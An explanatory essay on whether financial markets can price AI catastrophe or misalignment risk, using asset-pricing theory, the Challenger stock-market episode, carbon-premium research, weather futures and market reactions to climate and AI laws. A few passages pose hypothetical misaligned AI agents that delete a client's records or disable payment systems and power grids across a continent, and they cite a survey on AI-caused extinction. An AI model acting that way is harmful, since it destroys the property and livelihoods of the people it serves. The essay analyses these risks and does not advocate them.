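# Can financial markets price catastrophic or misalignment risk from AI?

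## How a price can carry a forecast of disaster

Anyone who buys a share, a bond or an insurance policy pays now for money that may arrive later, so the price depends on what buyers and sellers expect to happen in between. Economists use prices to infer those expectations. They estimate expected inflation from the gap between the yields on two kinds of government bond, and the chance of a stock market crash from the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a set price. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some economists have tried to infer from bond yields and share prices whether investors expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring very fast growth, a catastrophe or neither.

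Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or human prospects as much as the industrial revolution did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, take the idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky and split it into two cases: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI that drives humanity extinct. The more usual term is "misaligned AI", which means AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Papers on asset pricing often use it as shorthand for extinction, but it also covers much smaller failures, and what a price can reveal depends heavily on the size of the failure.

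### The pricing equation

Modern asset pricing rests on one equation: P = E[M × payoff]. P is the price, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures. M, the stochastic discount factor, is the weight a market gives to one unit of consumption in each future.

*Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell, 2014) derives the equation from the simplest possible asset, a ticket that pays $1 in one particular future and nothing in any other. If the ticket costs q and that future has probability π, then M is q/π, the price per unit of probability. Any other asset is a bundle of such tickets, so its price is the sum, over all futures, of π × M × payoff.

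M differs between futures because an extra dollar helps people more when they are poor. In Campbell's derivation, an investor who plans spending sensibly trades until M equals β × u′(C) / u′(C₀). Here C₀ is consumption today, C is consumption in the given future, u′ is marginal utility (the benefit from one more unit of consumption), and β is a number slightly below one that reflects impatience. Economists often assume that marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. A disaster that halves everyone's consumption then gives an M of about 4.

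An asset that pays badly when M is high costs less than its average payoff would suggest, so its owners earn more on average than they would on a safe asset. This extra expected return is the risk premium. Campbell writes it as −(1 + Rf) × Cov(M, R − Rf), where R is the asset's return, Rf is the return on a safe asset, and Cov measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. A contract that pays out in a depression has a negative premium because people will hold it even if they expect to lose a little money on it.

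Because of the same weighting, a price does not directly give a probability. Dividing the price of a $1 ticket by the price of a safe bond gives π × M / E[M], which economists call the risk-neutral probability. It combines how likely an event is with how much investors would value money if it happened. In *Market-Based Probabilities*, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues explain why the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published such figures, including one for a 20% rise in the S&P 500. They argue that a policymaker who weighs costs now against benefits later should care how valuable resources will be in each outcome. The combination is a problem for a forecaster, who wants only the probability. Suppose, as in their example, that the figure for a 20% fall in property prices is higher than the figure for a 20% rise. Feldman and colleagues conclude that investors value resources more highly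 in the fall, but that follows only if the two moves are equally likely. The figure could also be higher because investors think the fall is more likely.

A safe bond pays one unit in every future, so its price is E[M], and the safe interest rate follows from 1 + Rf = 1/E[M]. In Campbell's example, a rate of 2% corresponds to an average M of about 0.98. If the equation counts payoffs in goods, this rate is the real interest rate, the rate after expected inflation. An ordinary bond pays a nominal rate, in dollars that may buy less by the time they arrive. The U.S. government has also sold inflation-linked bonds since 1997. Their principal rises and falls with consumer prices, as the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains. On November 16, 2026, the ten-year nominal yield was 5.12% and the ten-year real yield was 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury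 Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The gap of 2.2 percentage points is roughly the inflation that investors expected. Chow and colleagues prefer inflation-linked bonds because the real rate can be observed directly, without estimating expected inflation.

### How news reaches a price

Market prices help a forecaster only if traders have relevant information. The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use it to earn unusual profits. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to the Nobel prize that the economist Eugene Fama shared that year, distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis, in which the information is past prices, all public information, or private information as well. The academy considers the third version unrealistic.

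In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the hypothesis to argue that either low real interest rates correctly indicate that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly wrong and an investor can profit by betting that rates will rise. Fama pointed out that arguments of this type face the joint hypothesis problem. Testing whether prices are right requires a model of the right price, including a model of M, so if the test fails, either the market or the model may be wrong.

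Researchers usually get around this by looking at a short period, in which M has little time to change. In an event study, they use earlier data to estimate how a share normally moves with the whole market, then subtract that normal movement from the share's actual movement around the time of some news. The remainder is the abnormal return. Averaging it over many similar events removes much of the noise. The academy reproduces one such study, of 88 American firms that announced their first dividends. Their shares rose about 5% around the announcement and showed no significant abnormal return afterwards. Most event studies find the same pattern, though after companies report earnings, share prices have tended to keep drifting in the direction of their initial move.

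One famous case is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. Eastern time on January 28, 1986. The news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. Four listed companies were the main contractors: Rockwell International built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets. In June a presidential commission concluded that seals in Thiokol's boosters, the O-rings, had failed in the cold.

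*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) found that traders had apparently picked out Thiokol on the first day. Its shares closed down 11.86%, more than six times their usual daily variation. Martin Marietta lost 3.25%, Rockwell 2.48% and Lockheed 2.14%, all within two standard deviations of a normal day's return. Thiokol's loss lasted, while the other three kept up with the market or beat it over the next two months.

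Maloney and Mulherin argue that the market had identified Thiokol within minutes, but their evidence for this is weaker. At 11:52 sell orders for Thiokol so outnumbered buy orders that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it, while trading in the others continued. But when Thiokol next traded, at 12:36, it was down 6% from its price before the explosion, and Martin Marietta was down 8%. At one o'clock their declines were still only about a percentage point apart, and the gap became clear over the afternoon. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (1996), an earlier study by Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues, reports that the market identified Thiokol "within days".

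The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), suggested a more ordinary explanation in *Crowds and market caps*. The shuttle program was going to stop for a long time whatever the cause, and that would hurt a rocket specialist like Thiokol more than three big diversified companies. But Thiokol was in fact a small conglomerate that also made salt, chemicals and airbags, as the writer James Surowiecki replied in the comments. Maloney and Mulherin report that NASA accounted for 18% of Thiokol's sales and 9% to 12% of the others', which would justify a fall of about 4.5% in Thiokol's shares. The actual fall erased about $200 million of Thiokol's market value, close to the roughly $207 million in settlements, penalties and lost profits that they attribute to the accident. That match deserves some caution, because $150 million of the $207 million is assumed profit on a contract for which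 Thiokol never bid.

Who brought the information to the market remains unclear. Thiokol engineers had recommended a postponement that morning, and the company had appealed for help with the seals at an engineering conference three months earlier. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported insider sales that day, although junior engineers would not have had to report any. There was also little money to be made. Those who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided a combined loss of at most $113,575. Buying shares in the other three companies as they fell and selling at the close would have earned 0.53%, less than the Dow Jones index's 1.13% rise that day.

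The hours before the launch are a better test of whether prices can warn of a catastrophe. Thiokol's shares were slightly up that morning, and Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading or short selling (bets on a fall) around earlier launches. Traders may still have taken the danger into account, because its effect on the price would have been too small to notice. One commenter on Quiggin's post recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's report that engineers put the odds of a shuttle disaster at 1 in 100. A 1% chance of a 12% loss should lower a share price by 0.12%, and Thiokol's shares typically moved by 1.9% in a day.

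Traders can also quickly reach the wrong answer. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the stock that fell most was Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned Thiokol. According to figures in the same comment thread, it fell 11.66%, against about 3% for Lockheed Martin and 1.5% for Boeing. Attention soon turned to foam from the external fuel tank, which Lockheed Martin made. Surowiecki accepted that the market was wrong and thought traders had relied on their memory of 1986. The Challenger case is weaker evidence of collective insight than its fame suggests, because the market was right in only one of the two disasters and boosters are an obvious suspect after any fiery explosion.

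### Three kinds of loss

In both shuttle disasters, the financial loss fell on a few companies, and everyone else's money was worth as much as before. Larger disasters also change M. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening next year, and M is 1 in normal times. Compare a safe bond, which promises one unit whatever happens, with a claim that pays one unit unless the disaster happens.

| Who bears the loss | M in the disaster | Price of safe bond | Price of claim | Price-implied probability |
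|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owners of one firm | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Everyone, who become poor | 4 | 1.06 | 0.98 | about 7.5% |
| Everyone, with no survivors | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0% |

If the disaster ruins only one firm, the claim is like a share in that firm, and its discount against the bond equals the true probability of the disaster.

If the disaster makes everyone poor, the bond is worth more because it still pays when people most need the money. Its price is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.06. The claim still costs 0.98, so the price-implied probability is 1 − 0.98/1.06, or about 7.5%, nearly four times the true 2%. The claim breaks even on average and the bond loses 5.7%, so the risk premium is 5.7 percentage points. The ratio of prices would be the same if investors thought the disaster was 7.5% likely and would value money no more than usual if it came.

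If nobody survives, a payment has no value to anyone, so M is zero. The bond is then worth no more than the claim, because the two differ only in a future where nobody can spend the money. Raising the chance of extinction to 50% would take both prices to 0.50 and leave their ratio at one. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove more generally that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay at the same date depends only on futures in which M is above zero. They add that M could also be zero in a world of such plenty that nobody needs more, so price ratios would not reflect the chance of that outcome either.

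The level of the bond price still changes. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0.98, which means the real interest rate rises from zero to about 2%. This is why economists who look for extinction risk turn to interest rates. But the price is also 0.98 in Campbell's illustration of an ordinary 2% rate, which involves no danger. Impatience or expected growth could also produce that price.

Misaligned AI could cause any of these losses. An AI agent that deletes a client's records would mainly lose money for the shareholders of the firm that sold it. One that disables payment systems or power grids across a continent would leave almost everyone poorer but alive, and safe assets would gain value. Other outcomes are harder to classify. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"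 as a result of human-level AI. Disempowered people might still own bonds, but no one knows whether they could spend the proceeds or what M would be.

A high probability of disaster will therefore move a price recognizably only if informed people can trade on what they know and the payoff is worth something to them when it arrives. Whether a market could carry a forecast of an AI disaster depends on who bears the loss and whether anyone can collect on it.

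## Did share prices include the risk of a move away from fossil fuels?

Climate policy has given economists a long test of whether share prices include a large, slow-moving danger that people disagree about. Transition risk is the risk that climate policy, technology or changing demand reduces the value of carbon-intensive companies. It would hurt some companies far more than others, investors who avoided it would survive to spend their gains, and they can buy data on companies' emissions going back to the early 2000s. These features should make it much easier for traders to price than an AI catastrophe.

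### What a carbon premium would look like

Economists call high-emission companies brown and low-emission companies green. If investors want to be paid for bearing transition risk, they will pay less for brown shares today and so earn more on them, on average, later. This extra return is the carbon premium, and most studies look for it in past returns.

Past returns also include the effects of surprises, which can hide the premium or make it look negative. Suppose a brown company pays its shareholders $10 a year indefinitely. If investors require a return of 8%, the shares are worth $125. If investors then become more worried about climate policy and require 10%, the price drops to $100, and existing shareholders lose 20%. From then on the shares earn two percentage points a year more than before, but those shareholders need about twelve years to catch up with someone who earned 8% throughout.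 Most studies of the carbon premium cover 13 to 20 years, so if investors began to price transition risk partway through, brown shares could easily show poor returns for the whole period.

High returns on brown shares are just as ambiguous, because they could compensate investors for risk or result from investors underestimating brown companies' profits. CEPR's *Why carbon emissions are associated with higher stock returns* warns that researchers tend to choose whichever explanation suits the view they already hold.

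Theory does not settle whether the premium should be positive. Campbell's formula implies that investors demand a premium only for losses that tend to come when money is unusually valuable. *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance?* (Atilgan, Demirtas and colleagues, 2024) describes the possibilities. If a climate disaster prompts governments to act, brown shares fall when people are already worse off, and the premium is positive. If governments act during booms, when production and pollution are high, the premium is negative. If the timing depends on something unrelated to the economy, such as a diplomatic breakthrough, there is no premium. Brown shares would then be cheap because investors expect lower profits, but they would not earn more afterwards. A study that finds no carbon premium therefore does not show that investors ignored the risk.

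### The dispute over past returns

*Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2019), the study that started the dispute, found a premium. It compared the monthly returns of 3,421 American companies between 2005 and 2017 with their emissions, using figures from the data vendor Trucost. These emissions fall into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, for example from its own factories and trucks. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, heat and steam it buys. Scope 3 covers other emissions linked to its business, but the study used only those from its supply chain.

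Bolton and Kacperczyk compared companies' share returns after adjusting for size, industry, profitability, recent share-price trends and other characteristics that predict returns. Shares in companies whose scope 1 emissions were one standard deviation higher returned 1.8 percentage points more a year. The difference was 2.9 points for scope 2 emissions and 4.0 points for scope 3. Shares in companies whose emissions were growing faster also returned more.

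Bolton and Kacperczyk considered two other explanations for the higher returns on heavy emitters' shares. If investors had underpriced the risk, green shares should have beaten brown ones, and they did not. If ethical investors had pushed prices down by selling, returns should have been higher for the companies they sold. Institutions held less of companies with high direct (scope 1) emissions per dollar of sales, but only in oil and gas, utilities and the motor industry, and returns did not rise with emissions per dollar of sales. Bolton and Kacperczyk concluded that investors were already demanding compensation for carbon risk. In *Global Pricing of Carbon‐Transition Risk*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2023) then studied 14,400 companies in 77 countries and reported higher returns for heavier emitters in all sectors and most countries.

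In the American result, the premium followed total emissions and had no relation to emissions intensity, which is emissions divided by sales. This is awkward because intensity seems closer to what a shareholder stands to lose. Under a carbon tax of $50 a ton, a company with $10 billion of sales and 1 million tons of emissions would pay $50 million, or 0.5% of its sales. A company with $100 million of sales and 100,000 tons would pay $5 million, or 5% of its sales, despite emitting a tenth as much. Bolton and Kacperczyk answer that regulators are more likely to target the largest emitters, and that renewable energy will first displace fossil fuels in big operations, which can spread the fixed cost of switching.

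Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, argued that total emissions were a proxy for company size and growth. They repeated the analysis on 2,669 American companies between 2005 and 2019. More than 70% of the emissions figures in standard American databases are vendors' estimates, because most companies do not disclose their own. These estimates depend heavily on sales. In this sample, the correlation between scope 1 emissions and sales was 0.73 when emissions were estimated and 0.25 when they were disclosed.

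The table gives their results. Each number is the difference in monthly return, in percentage points, between two companies, one of which emits about 2.7 times as much as the other (a difference of one in the natural logarithm). An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Emissions data and adjustments | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no company characteristics | −0.034 | −0.039 | −0.041 |
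| All data, adjusted for size and industry | 0.089* | 0.139* | 0.245* |
| All data, all adjustments | 0.060 | 0.120* | 0.262* |
| Estimated emissions only, all adjustments | 0.135* | 0.204* | 0.300* |
| Disclosed emissions only, all adjustments | −0.022 | 0.028 | 0.223* |

The premium appeared only after Aswani and colleagues adjusted for both company size and industry. Emissions and size are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate in a regression, which makes the estimates unstable. Among companies that disclosed their emissions, the premium was not significant for scopes 1 and 2. It remained for scope 3, perhaps because even companies that disclose have to estimate their suppliers' emissions. Higher emissions intensity was not associated with higher returns in any version of the analysis.

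Bolton and Kacperczyk replied that disclosure reduces uncertainty, so companies that disclose should have a smaller premium, and that they had found a premium for disclosed emissions anyway. In a rejoinder, Aswani and colleagues acknowledged this result but could reproduce it only with Trucost's own industry categories and a strict definition of disclosure. They also questioned a finding that the premium had grown after the 2015 Paris Agreement to limit global warming. Trucost had greatly expanded its coverage at about that time, and nearly all the companies it added had only estimated emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk had reported that without these companies, the premium was insignificant in the two years after Paris.

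Zhang (2024), in *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, found that Trucost's figures for American companies typically reach investors ten months after the end of the financial year. Earlier studies had matched returns with emissions from the same year, which investors could not yet have known. This matters because, as Markwat, Hanauer and Swinkels (2026) explain in *The Illusion of the Carbon Premium*, vendors usually estimate a company's emissions by multiplying its revenue by its industry's average emissions per unit of revenue. Ranking companies by this year's estimated emissions therefore partly means ranking them by this year's revenue, and shares tend to rise when revenue turns out to be high.

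Zhang used emissions-intensity figures that investors had at the time. Between 2009 and 2021, brown American shares returned 0.39 percentage points a month less than green ones on the scope 1 measure and 0.27 points less on scope 2. In the published version, Zhang reports no significant difference worldwide. Markwat and colleagues, who work at the asset manager Robeco, closely reproduced the original premium with same-year emissions, but it disappeared when they delayed the emissions data properly.

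Atilgan and colleagues looked at when investors earned the carbon premium, the higher return on shares in high-emission companies. A reward for bearing risk should build up gradually. If investors had underestimated these companies' profits, much of the gain should come when the companies report their earnings. In Trucost data for 2002 to 2021, companies with higher emissions beat analysts' forecasts by more, and their shares rose more in the three days around each report. Those days make up about 5% of the trading year but accounted for 30% to 50% of the premium. In another version of the paper, Atilgan and colleagues put the share at 20% to 40%.

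They suggest that emissions harmed society without costing the companies much, so companies that spent nothing on cutting emissions earned more than analysts expected. But the timing problem probably also affects this result, because their tests compare each year's earnings surprise with the same year's emissions. A company with unexpectedly high sales would have both a good earnings surprise and higher estimated emissions, even if carbon had nothing to do with its success. The relation disappeared among companies that disclosed their emissions.

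The answer depends on which of many defensible choices a researcher makes. In *Non-Standard Errors in Carbon Premia*, Beyer and Bauckloh (2024) combined the options for 11 ordinary decisions, such as which emissions to use, how long to lag them and whether to give large companies more weight, to get 116,640 ways of comparing brown and green American shares between 2009 and 2022. On average, brown shares returned 0.16 percentage points a month less than green ones. Their returns were statistically significantly higher in fewer than 1% of the versions and significantly lower in 6%. Leaving out 2022, when energy shares did well after Russia invaded Ukraine, doubles the average shortfall to 0.33 points. That 0.17-point change is about two-thirds of the 0.26-point range that covers the middle half of all the versions.

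### What investors expected

Zhang interprets the poor returns on brown shares as a sign that investors have begun but not finished pricing in transition risk, as in the example of the share that fell from $125 to $100. To test this, economists need to separate what investors expected from what surprised them.

Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2021), in *Dissecting Green Returns*, found that green American shares had gained relative to brown ones, but that the gain disappeared once they removed the effect of unexpected increases in concern about the climate. They also estimated expected returns from the implied cost of capital, which is the discount rate at which forecasts of a company's profits justify its current share price. Both methods gave lower expected returns for green shares than for brown ones.

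That gap may have little to do with risk. As Pástor and colleagues explain, many investors accept a lower return on green assets because they get satisfaction from holding them. German government bonds show this preference almost in isolation. Germany sells green bonds alongside nearly identical ordinary bonds, and the ordinary bonds yield more, although the same government owes the money on both.

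The implied cost of capital also fails to distinguish between investors demanding a higher return for bearing a risk and investors expecting lower profits because of it. If investors expect a carbon tax but analysts leave it out of their profit forecasts, brown shares will look cheap compared with the forecasts, and the calculation will give a high expected return when investors merely expect lower profits. This could easily happen, since Bolton and Kacperczyk note that analysts' usual projections do not directly mention carbon emissions. The problem matters for measuring a premium but matters less for whether share prices include the risk, because investors have marked the shares down in either case.

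Markwat and colleagues compared the cost of capital of high- and low-emission American companies within the same sectors. The two moved largely together until the Paris Agreement. The cost for high-emission companies then rose relative to that for low-emission companies for several years, and the gap has been roughly stable since 2019. This is probably the best evidence that share prices came to reflect companies' carbon emissions.

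*Beyond Brown* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) separated energy companies from other brown companies and found that the increase in the premium reported after the Paris Agreement came largely from the oil crash of 2014 to 2016. Oil shocks change energy companies' prices and prospects, while other brown companies pass their higher costs on to customers. Comparing companies within sectors, as Markwat and colleagues did, should remove much of this effect, though some oil companies depend on the oil price more than others.

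Studies that measure exposure in other ways find effects among narrower groups of companies. Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker (2024) argue that most earlier tests contained measurement error. After correcting for it, they find that investors price emissions intensity, but largely because of a few industries that contain "super emitters". *The Network Origins of the Carbon Risk Premium* looks at carbon costs that reach a company through its business partners. The fifth of companies most exposed to these costs had an implied cost of capital 2.24 percentage points higher than the least exposed fifth.

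Exposure is easier to measure in Europe because many companies there already pay for their emissions. The EU Emissions Trading System limits the supply of tradable emission allowances for more than 10,000 power plants, factories and other installations. According to *The Price of Emissions* (2026), the cost to these companies is clear, but whether investors demand an extra return for bearing it is still an open question. Investors can subtract a cost this clear from profits, so they need an extra return only if the carbon price also tends to jump at bad times.

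Reactions to news are easier to interpret. Schuster (2026) reviewed 50 event studies of climate risk and found that policy and technology news tended to lower the share prices of carbon-intensive companies and raise those of low-carbon ones. Investors therefore know roughly which companies would lose. It remains unclear how large a loss they have already priced in and how likely they think it is. The discount on carbon-intensive companies' shares could reflect forecast losses, compensation for uncertainty, investors' tastes or some mixture of these.

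### Options and weather contracts

Researchers can use option prices without a long wait for returns, because each option covers a fixed period and has a price today. An out-of-the-money put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a price well below the current one. It pays off only if the share falls a long way, so its price shows how much investors will pay for protection against a very large loss.

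In *Carbon Tail Risk*, Ilhan, Sautner and Vilkov (2021) found that, among S&P 500 companies, this protection cost more for those with more carbon-intensive businesses. They expected this because nobody knows in advance which climate policies will pass or how much the policies will hurt each company. For carbon-intensive companies, protection became more expensive when public attention to climate change spiked and cheaper after Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election.

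These movements make the result more convincing than a comparison of companies alone would be. Carbon-intensive companies face other dangers, such as a collapse in the price of oil, but there is no obvious reason for those to rise and fall with public attention to the climate. Like other prices, the cost of protection can't be read directly as a probability, because it also depends on how much damage investors expect. A law that might pass in 2040 affects the price of an option that expires next year only if news about the law moves the share price before the option expires.

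The clearest example of markets successfully pricing climate change comes from contracts on the weather itself. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange offers monthly temperature futures for eight American cities. *Market expectations of a warming climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2021) compared the prices of these futures from 2001 to 2020 with climate models and weather-station records. Prices responded to forecasts for the next two weeks, and over the years they followed a warming trend close to the one in the climate models.

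Schlenker and Taylor then compared the trend across cities and seasons. Prices were closer to the models' output than to the trends at local weather stations, which suggests that traders paid attention to the science and did not just extend recent temperatures. The exception was February in the northeastern United States, where prices included a cooling effect from the polar vortex, a mass of cold Arctic air. Scientists had discovered this effect only recently, and the older models in the comparison did not include it.

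These prices are also unusually easy to interpret. A warm month in one city barely affects people's wealth, so the stochastic discount factor stays near its normal value and the price is close to a plain average forecast. Traders who get the trend wrong lose money within weeks and face the same bet again the next month.

But BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out that the prices in the study were taken only 10 to 30 days ahead. Traders kept up with the warming as it happened, but their expectations for 2050 and for how much damage the heat would do don't affect the price of a contract that ends next month.

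### Drought and rising seas

Share prices have reflected slower physical damage less accurately. Hong, Li and Xu (2019) ranked 31 countries by their long-term trend towards drought and followed the food companies listed in each. Where the trend was worse, food companies' profits later grew more slowly and their shares returned less. The drought data were public, so in an efficient market the shares would already have been cheaper and their later returns would not have been lower. Bolton and Kacperczyk list the study among the evidence that stock markets do not price climate damage efficiently.

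Food shares and temperature futures both depend on the weather, and traders in both markets had access to weather records. But a drought trend takes years to show up in profits, and in the meantime a food company can buy crops elsewhere, raise its prices or change its products. A trader who notices the trend has no set date when a bet on it will pay off.

Studies disagree about whether house prices reflect the risk of rising seas, and Bolton and Kacperczyk summarize several of them. Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2019) found that exposed coastal homes sold for 6.6% less than similar homes at higher elevations. Murfin and Spiegel (2020) found no sign of the risk in house prices, and Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020) found little evidence that it had lowered them. The effect of the risk is hard to isolate because low-lying homes are often nearer the beach, which buyers like.

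Bakkensen and Barrage (2017) found that beliefs about climate risk vary greatly in coastal areas and that house prices do not fully include the growing risk of floods. Such differences in belief affect house prices more than most share prices, because the people least worried about flooding are the most willing to buy exposed homes, and people who think those homes are overpriced have no easy way to bet against them.

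Finance experts mostly believe that markets underprice climate risk. Stroebel and Wurgler (2021) surveyed 861 finance academics, professionals, regulators and policy economists, and far more thought asset prices reflected too little climate risk than too much. But in an earlier survey by Krueger, Sautner and Starks, which Bolton and Kacperczyk cite, institutional investors considered carbon emissions a material risk and did not think it was substantially underpriced. The two surveys asked different people about somewhat different risks. Institutional investors also help set share prices, so they have a reason to defend them. Neither survey can replace evidence from prices, but the first shows that many experts would not take a calm market as evidence that the risk is low.

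### How AI risk compares

Prices tracked climate risk best where people could measure the exposure, learn the outcome soon and make the same bet again. Temperature futures meet all three conditions. Put options have a short horizon, but investors must guess how a climate policy would affect each company. A buyer of a beach house might wait thirty years to learn whether the price was right, and will not get to repeat the purchase.

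Losses from ordinary AI failures could be fairly similar to the better cases. If a company's AI agent deletes a client's records, the damage will probably appear in its accounts within a year or two, and similar accidents will happen to other companies. Investors can use the first losses to price later ones. However, they lack a good measure of exposure, because AI risk has no unit comparable to tons of carbon. A data vendor would probably have to score it using a company's industry, size and AI spending. Size and AI spending also rise when a company is growing, so researchers could repeat the mistake in the carbon studies and treat the rewards of growth as a premium on AI risk.

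Markets are much less suited to pricing a disaster that damages whole economies than to pricing temperature. Investors cannot know in advance whether the disaster will come soon, and they have no past cases from which to estimate the loss. Until it happens, sellers of protection who ignore the danger earn money every year, and buyers who pay a fair price seem to be wasting theirs. Traders in temperature futures would discover such an error within a few months. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect on the protection.

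The AI risk most similar to a move away from fossil fuels is that governments restrict AI. Like a carbon tax, a new AI law would affect companies that investors can identify, and legislators would vote on it on known dates. But share prices would reflect this risk even if investors thought the danger that prompted the law was imaginary, as long as they believed that legislators took it seriously.

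## How markets price laws before and after they pass

A vote on a law moves share prices only to the extent that it surprises investors. Suppose a share is worth $100 without a new law and $80 with it, and investors think the law has an 80% chance of passing. They will pay 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $80, or $84. If the law passes, the price falls by $4. The general formula is:

price change = (1 − prior probability) × effect if passed

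In this case, the share falls by 0.2 × 20% when the law passes, which is 4% of its value without the law (or 4.8% of the $84 price). An economist who looked only at the day of the vote would find a fifth of the loss, because the price had already fallen by $16 while the bill was advancing. If the law unexpectedly failed, the share would rise by $16, or 19%.

Nobody observes how likely investors thought a law was before it passed. A 4% fall when it passes could mean a 20% loss that they had thought 80% likely, or a 5% loss that they had thought 20% likely. Economists who study climate laws have found some ways around this problem.

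### Evidence from climate laws and elections

In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, Meng took the probability of the Waxman–Markey bill becoming law from a market where people traded contracts on that outcome. The bill would have capped U.S. greenhouse gas emissions and made companies hold tradable permits. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but it died in the Senate the next year.

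Meng compared share prices with the contract's price, which gave a running estimate of the bill's chances. If a company's share price typically falls 0.5% when the odds rise by 10 percentage points, a rise from 0% to 100% should lower it by 5%. On this basis, Meng estimated that the bill would have cut the value of listed companies by $150 billion, with larger losses in carbon-intensive industries. Industries that would have received free permits did better than similar ones that narrowly failed to qualify.

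The main weakness of this method is that other news can move both prices. For example, an economic recovery might raise share prices and make Congress more willing to pass an expensive climate bill, which would hide some of the bill's cost.

An expected law can also change behavior before anyone votes on it. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, found that oil futures prices fell when the Waxman–Markey climate bill became more likely to pass, for both near and distant delivery dates. Oil producers who expect a law to limit future demand have a reason to sell more now, which lowers current prices and raises consumption. A limit on AI training could have a similar effect if developers hurried to finish large models before it applied.

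In mid-July 2022, Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, refused to support new climate spending, and the chance of a climate law dropped to almost zero. Two weeks later he announced a deal on the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate measure in U.S. history, and the chance rose to near certainty. *The Effect of U.S. Climate Policy on Financial Markets* (Bauer, Offner and Rudebusch, 2023) found sizable share-price reactions to both surprises. The reactions differed by industry and by how green each company was, and caused no wider financial stress.

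Two reversals like these let us work out the prior probability from share prices alone. Suppose a solar company's shares fell 3% on Manchin's refusal and rose 10% on the second piece of news. The second move reflects a change from almost no chance of the law passing to near certainty, so it measures roughly the full effect of the law. The first move was 30% as large, so investors had probably put the odds at about 30% before the refusal.

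Elections are harder to interpret because they change expectations about many policies at once. In *Investor Rewards to Climate Responsibility* (2021), Ramelli, Wagner and colleagues studied the U.S. elections of 2016, which made strict climate policy much less likely, and 2020, which made it much more likely. Carbon-intensive companies gained in 2016, as expected. But companies with climate-responsible strategies also gained, especially those with long-term investors. Ramelli and colleagues suggest that these investors were betting on a "boomerang", in which a few years of lax policy would lead to stricter policy later. They see the 2020 election as that boomerang. If they are right, share prices in 2016 already reflected a guess about policy after the incoming government left office. However, companies that prepare for climate rules probably differ from others in many ways, and investors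 may also have valued some of those differences more after the election.

A small reaction can also mean that investors expect the government to compensate companies for their losses. Sen and von Schickfus followed the share prices of German energy companies during the development of a proposal to reduce coal power. They found that investors took the risk of closures into account but also expected compensation. If a power plant is worth €1 billion, and investors think it is 90% likely to close and expect the government to cover 80% of the loss, they will take only €180 million off the value of the company that owns it. Someone who ignored the compensation would conclude that investors put the chance of closure at 18%. CESifo's *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations* argues that governments should be clear about compensation as well as closures, because sudden changes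 in investors' expectations can disturb financial markets. Owners of AI data centers might likewise expect compensation if a government made them switch off equipment they had built legally.

Option prices can show that investors expect a political event to matter even when they disagree about the direction. *The Price of Political Uncertainty* (Kelly, Pastor and Veronesi, 2014) studied national elections and global summits using share-index options from 20 countries, according to VoxEU. Options tended to cost more if they covered one of these events. Suppose an index usually moves by about 1% a day, but an election will move it by 5%, with even odds of a rise or a fall. A one-month option that covers election day should then cost about 50% more than one that doesn't. The index might show no sign of this before the election, because the possible gain and loss cancel out.

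### Early AI rules

U.S. export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 are a fairly clear example of markets reacting to an AI rule. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had designed the H20 to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, and news reports early that month suggested that the Trump administration had dropped a plan to restrict it. After the market closed on April 15, Nvidia disclosed that it would need a license for these sales and expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. Its shares fell 6.9% the next day, while the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. The difference of 3.8 percentage points was worth roughly $100 billion, given Nvidia's market value of about $2.7 trillion. Nvidia's shares usually move more than the index, so the export news probably caused less than $100 billion of the loss. Still, the loss was so much larger than the write-off that investors must have expected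 years of lost sales.

Other AI laws are much harder to study this way. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers it would have affected most, were not publicly traded. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was, but it made most of its profits from other businesses. If the bill would have cut Alphabet's value by 1% and investors gave it even odds of becoming law, the veto should have raised the share price by about 0.5%, which is well within an ordinary day's movement.

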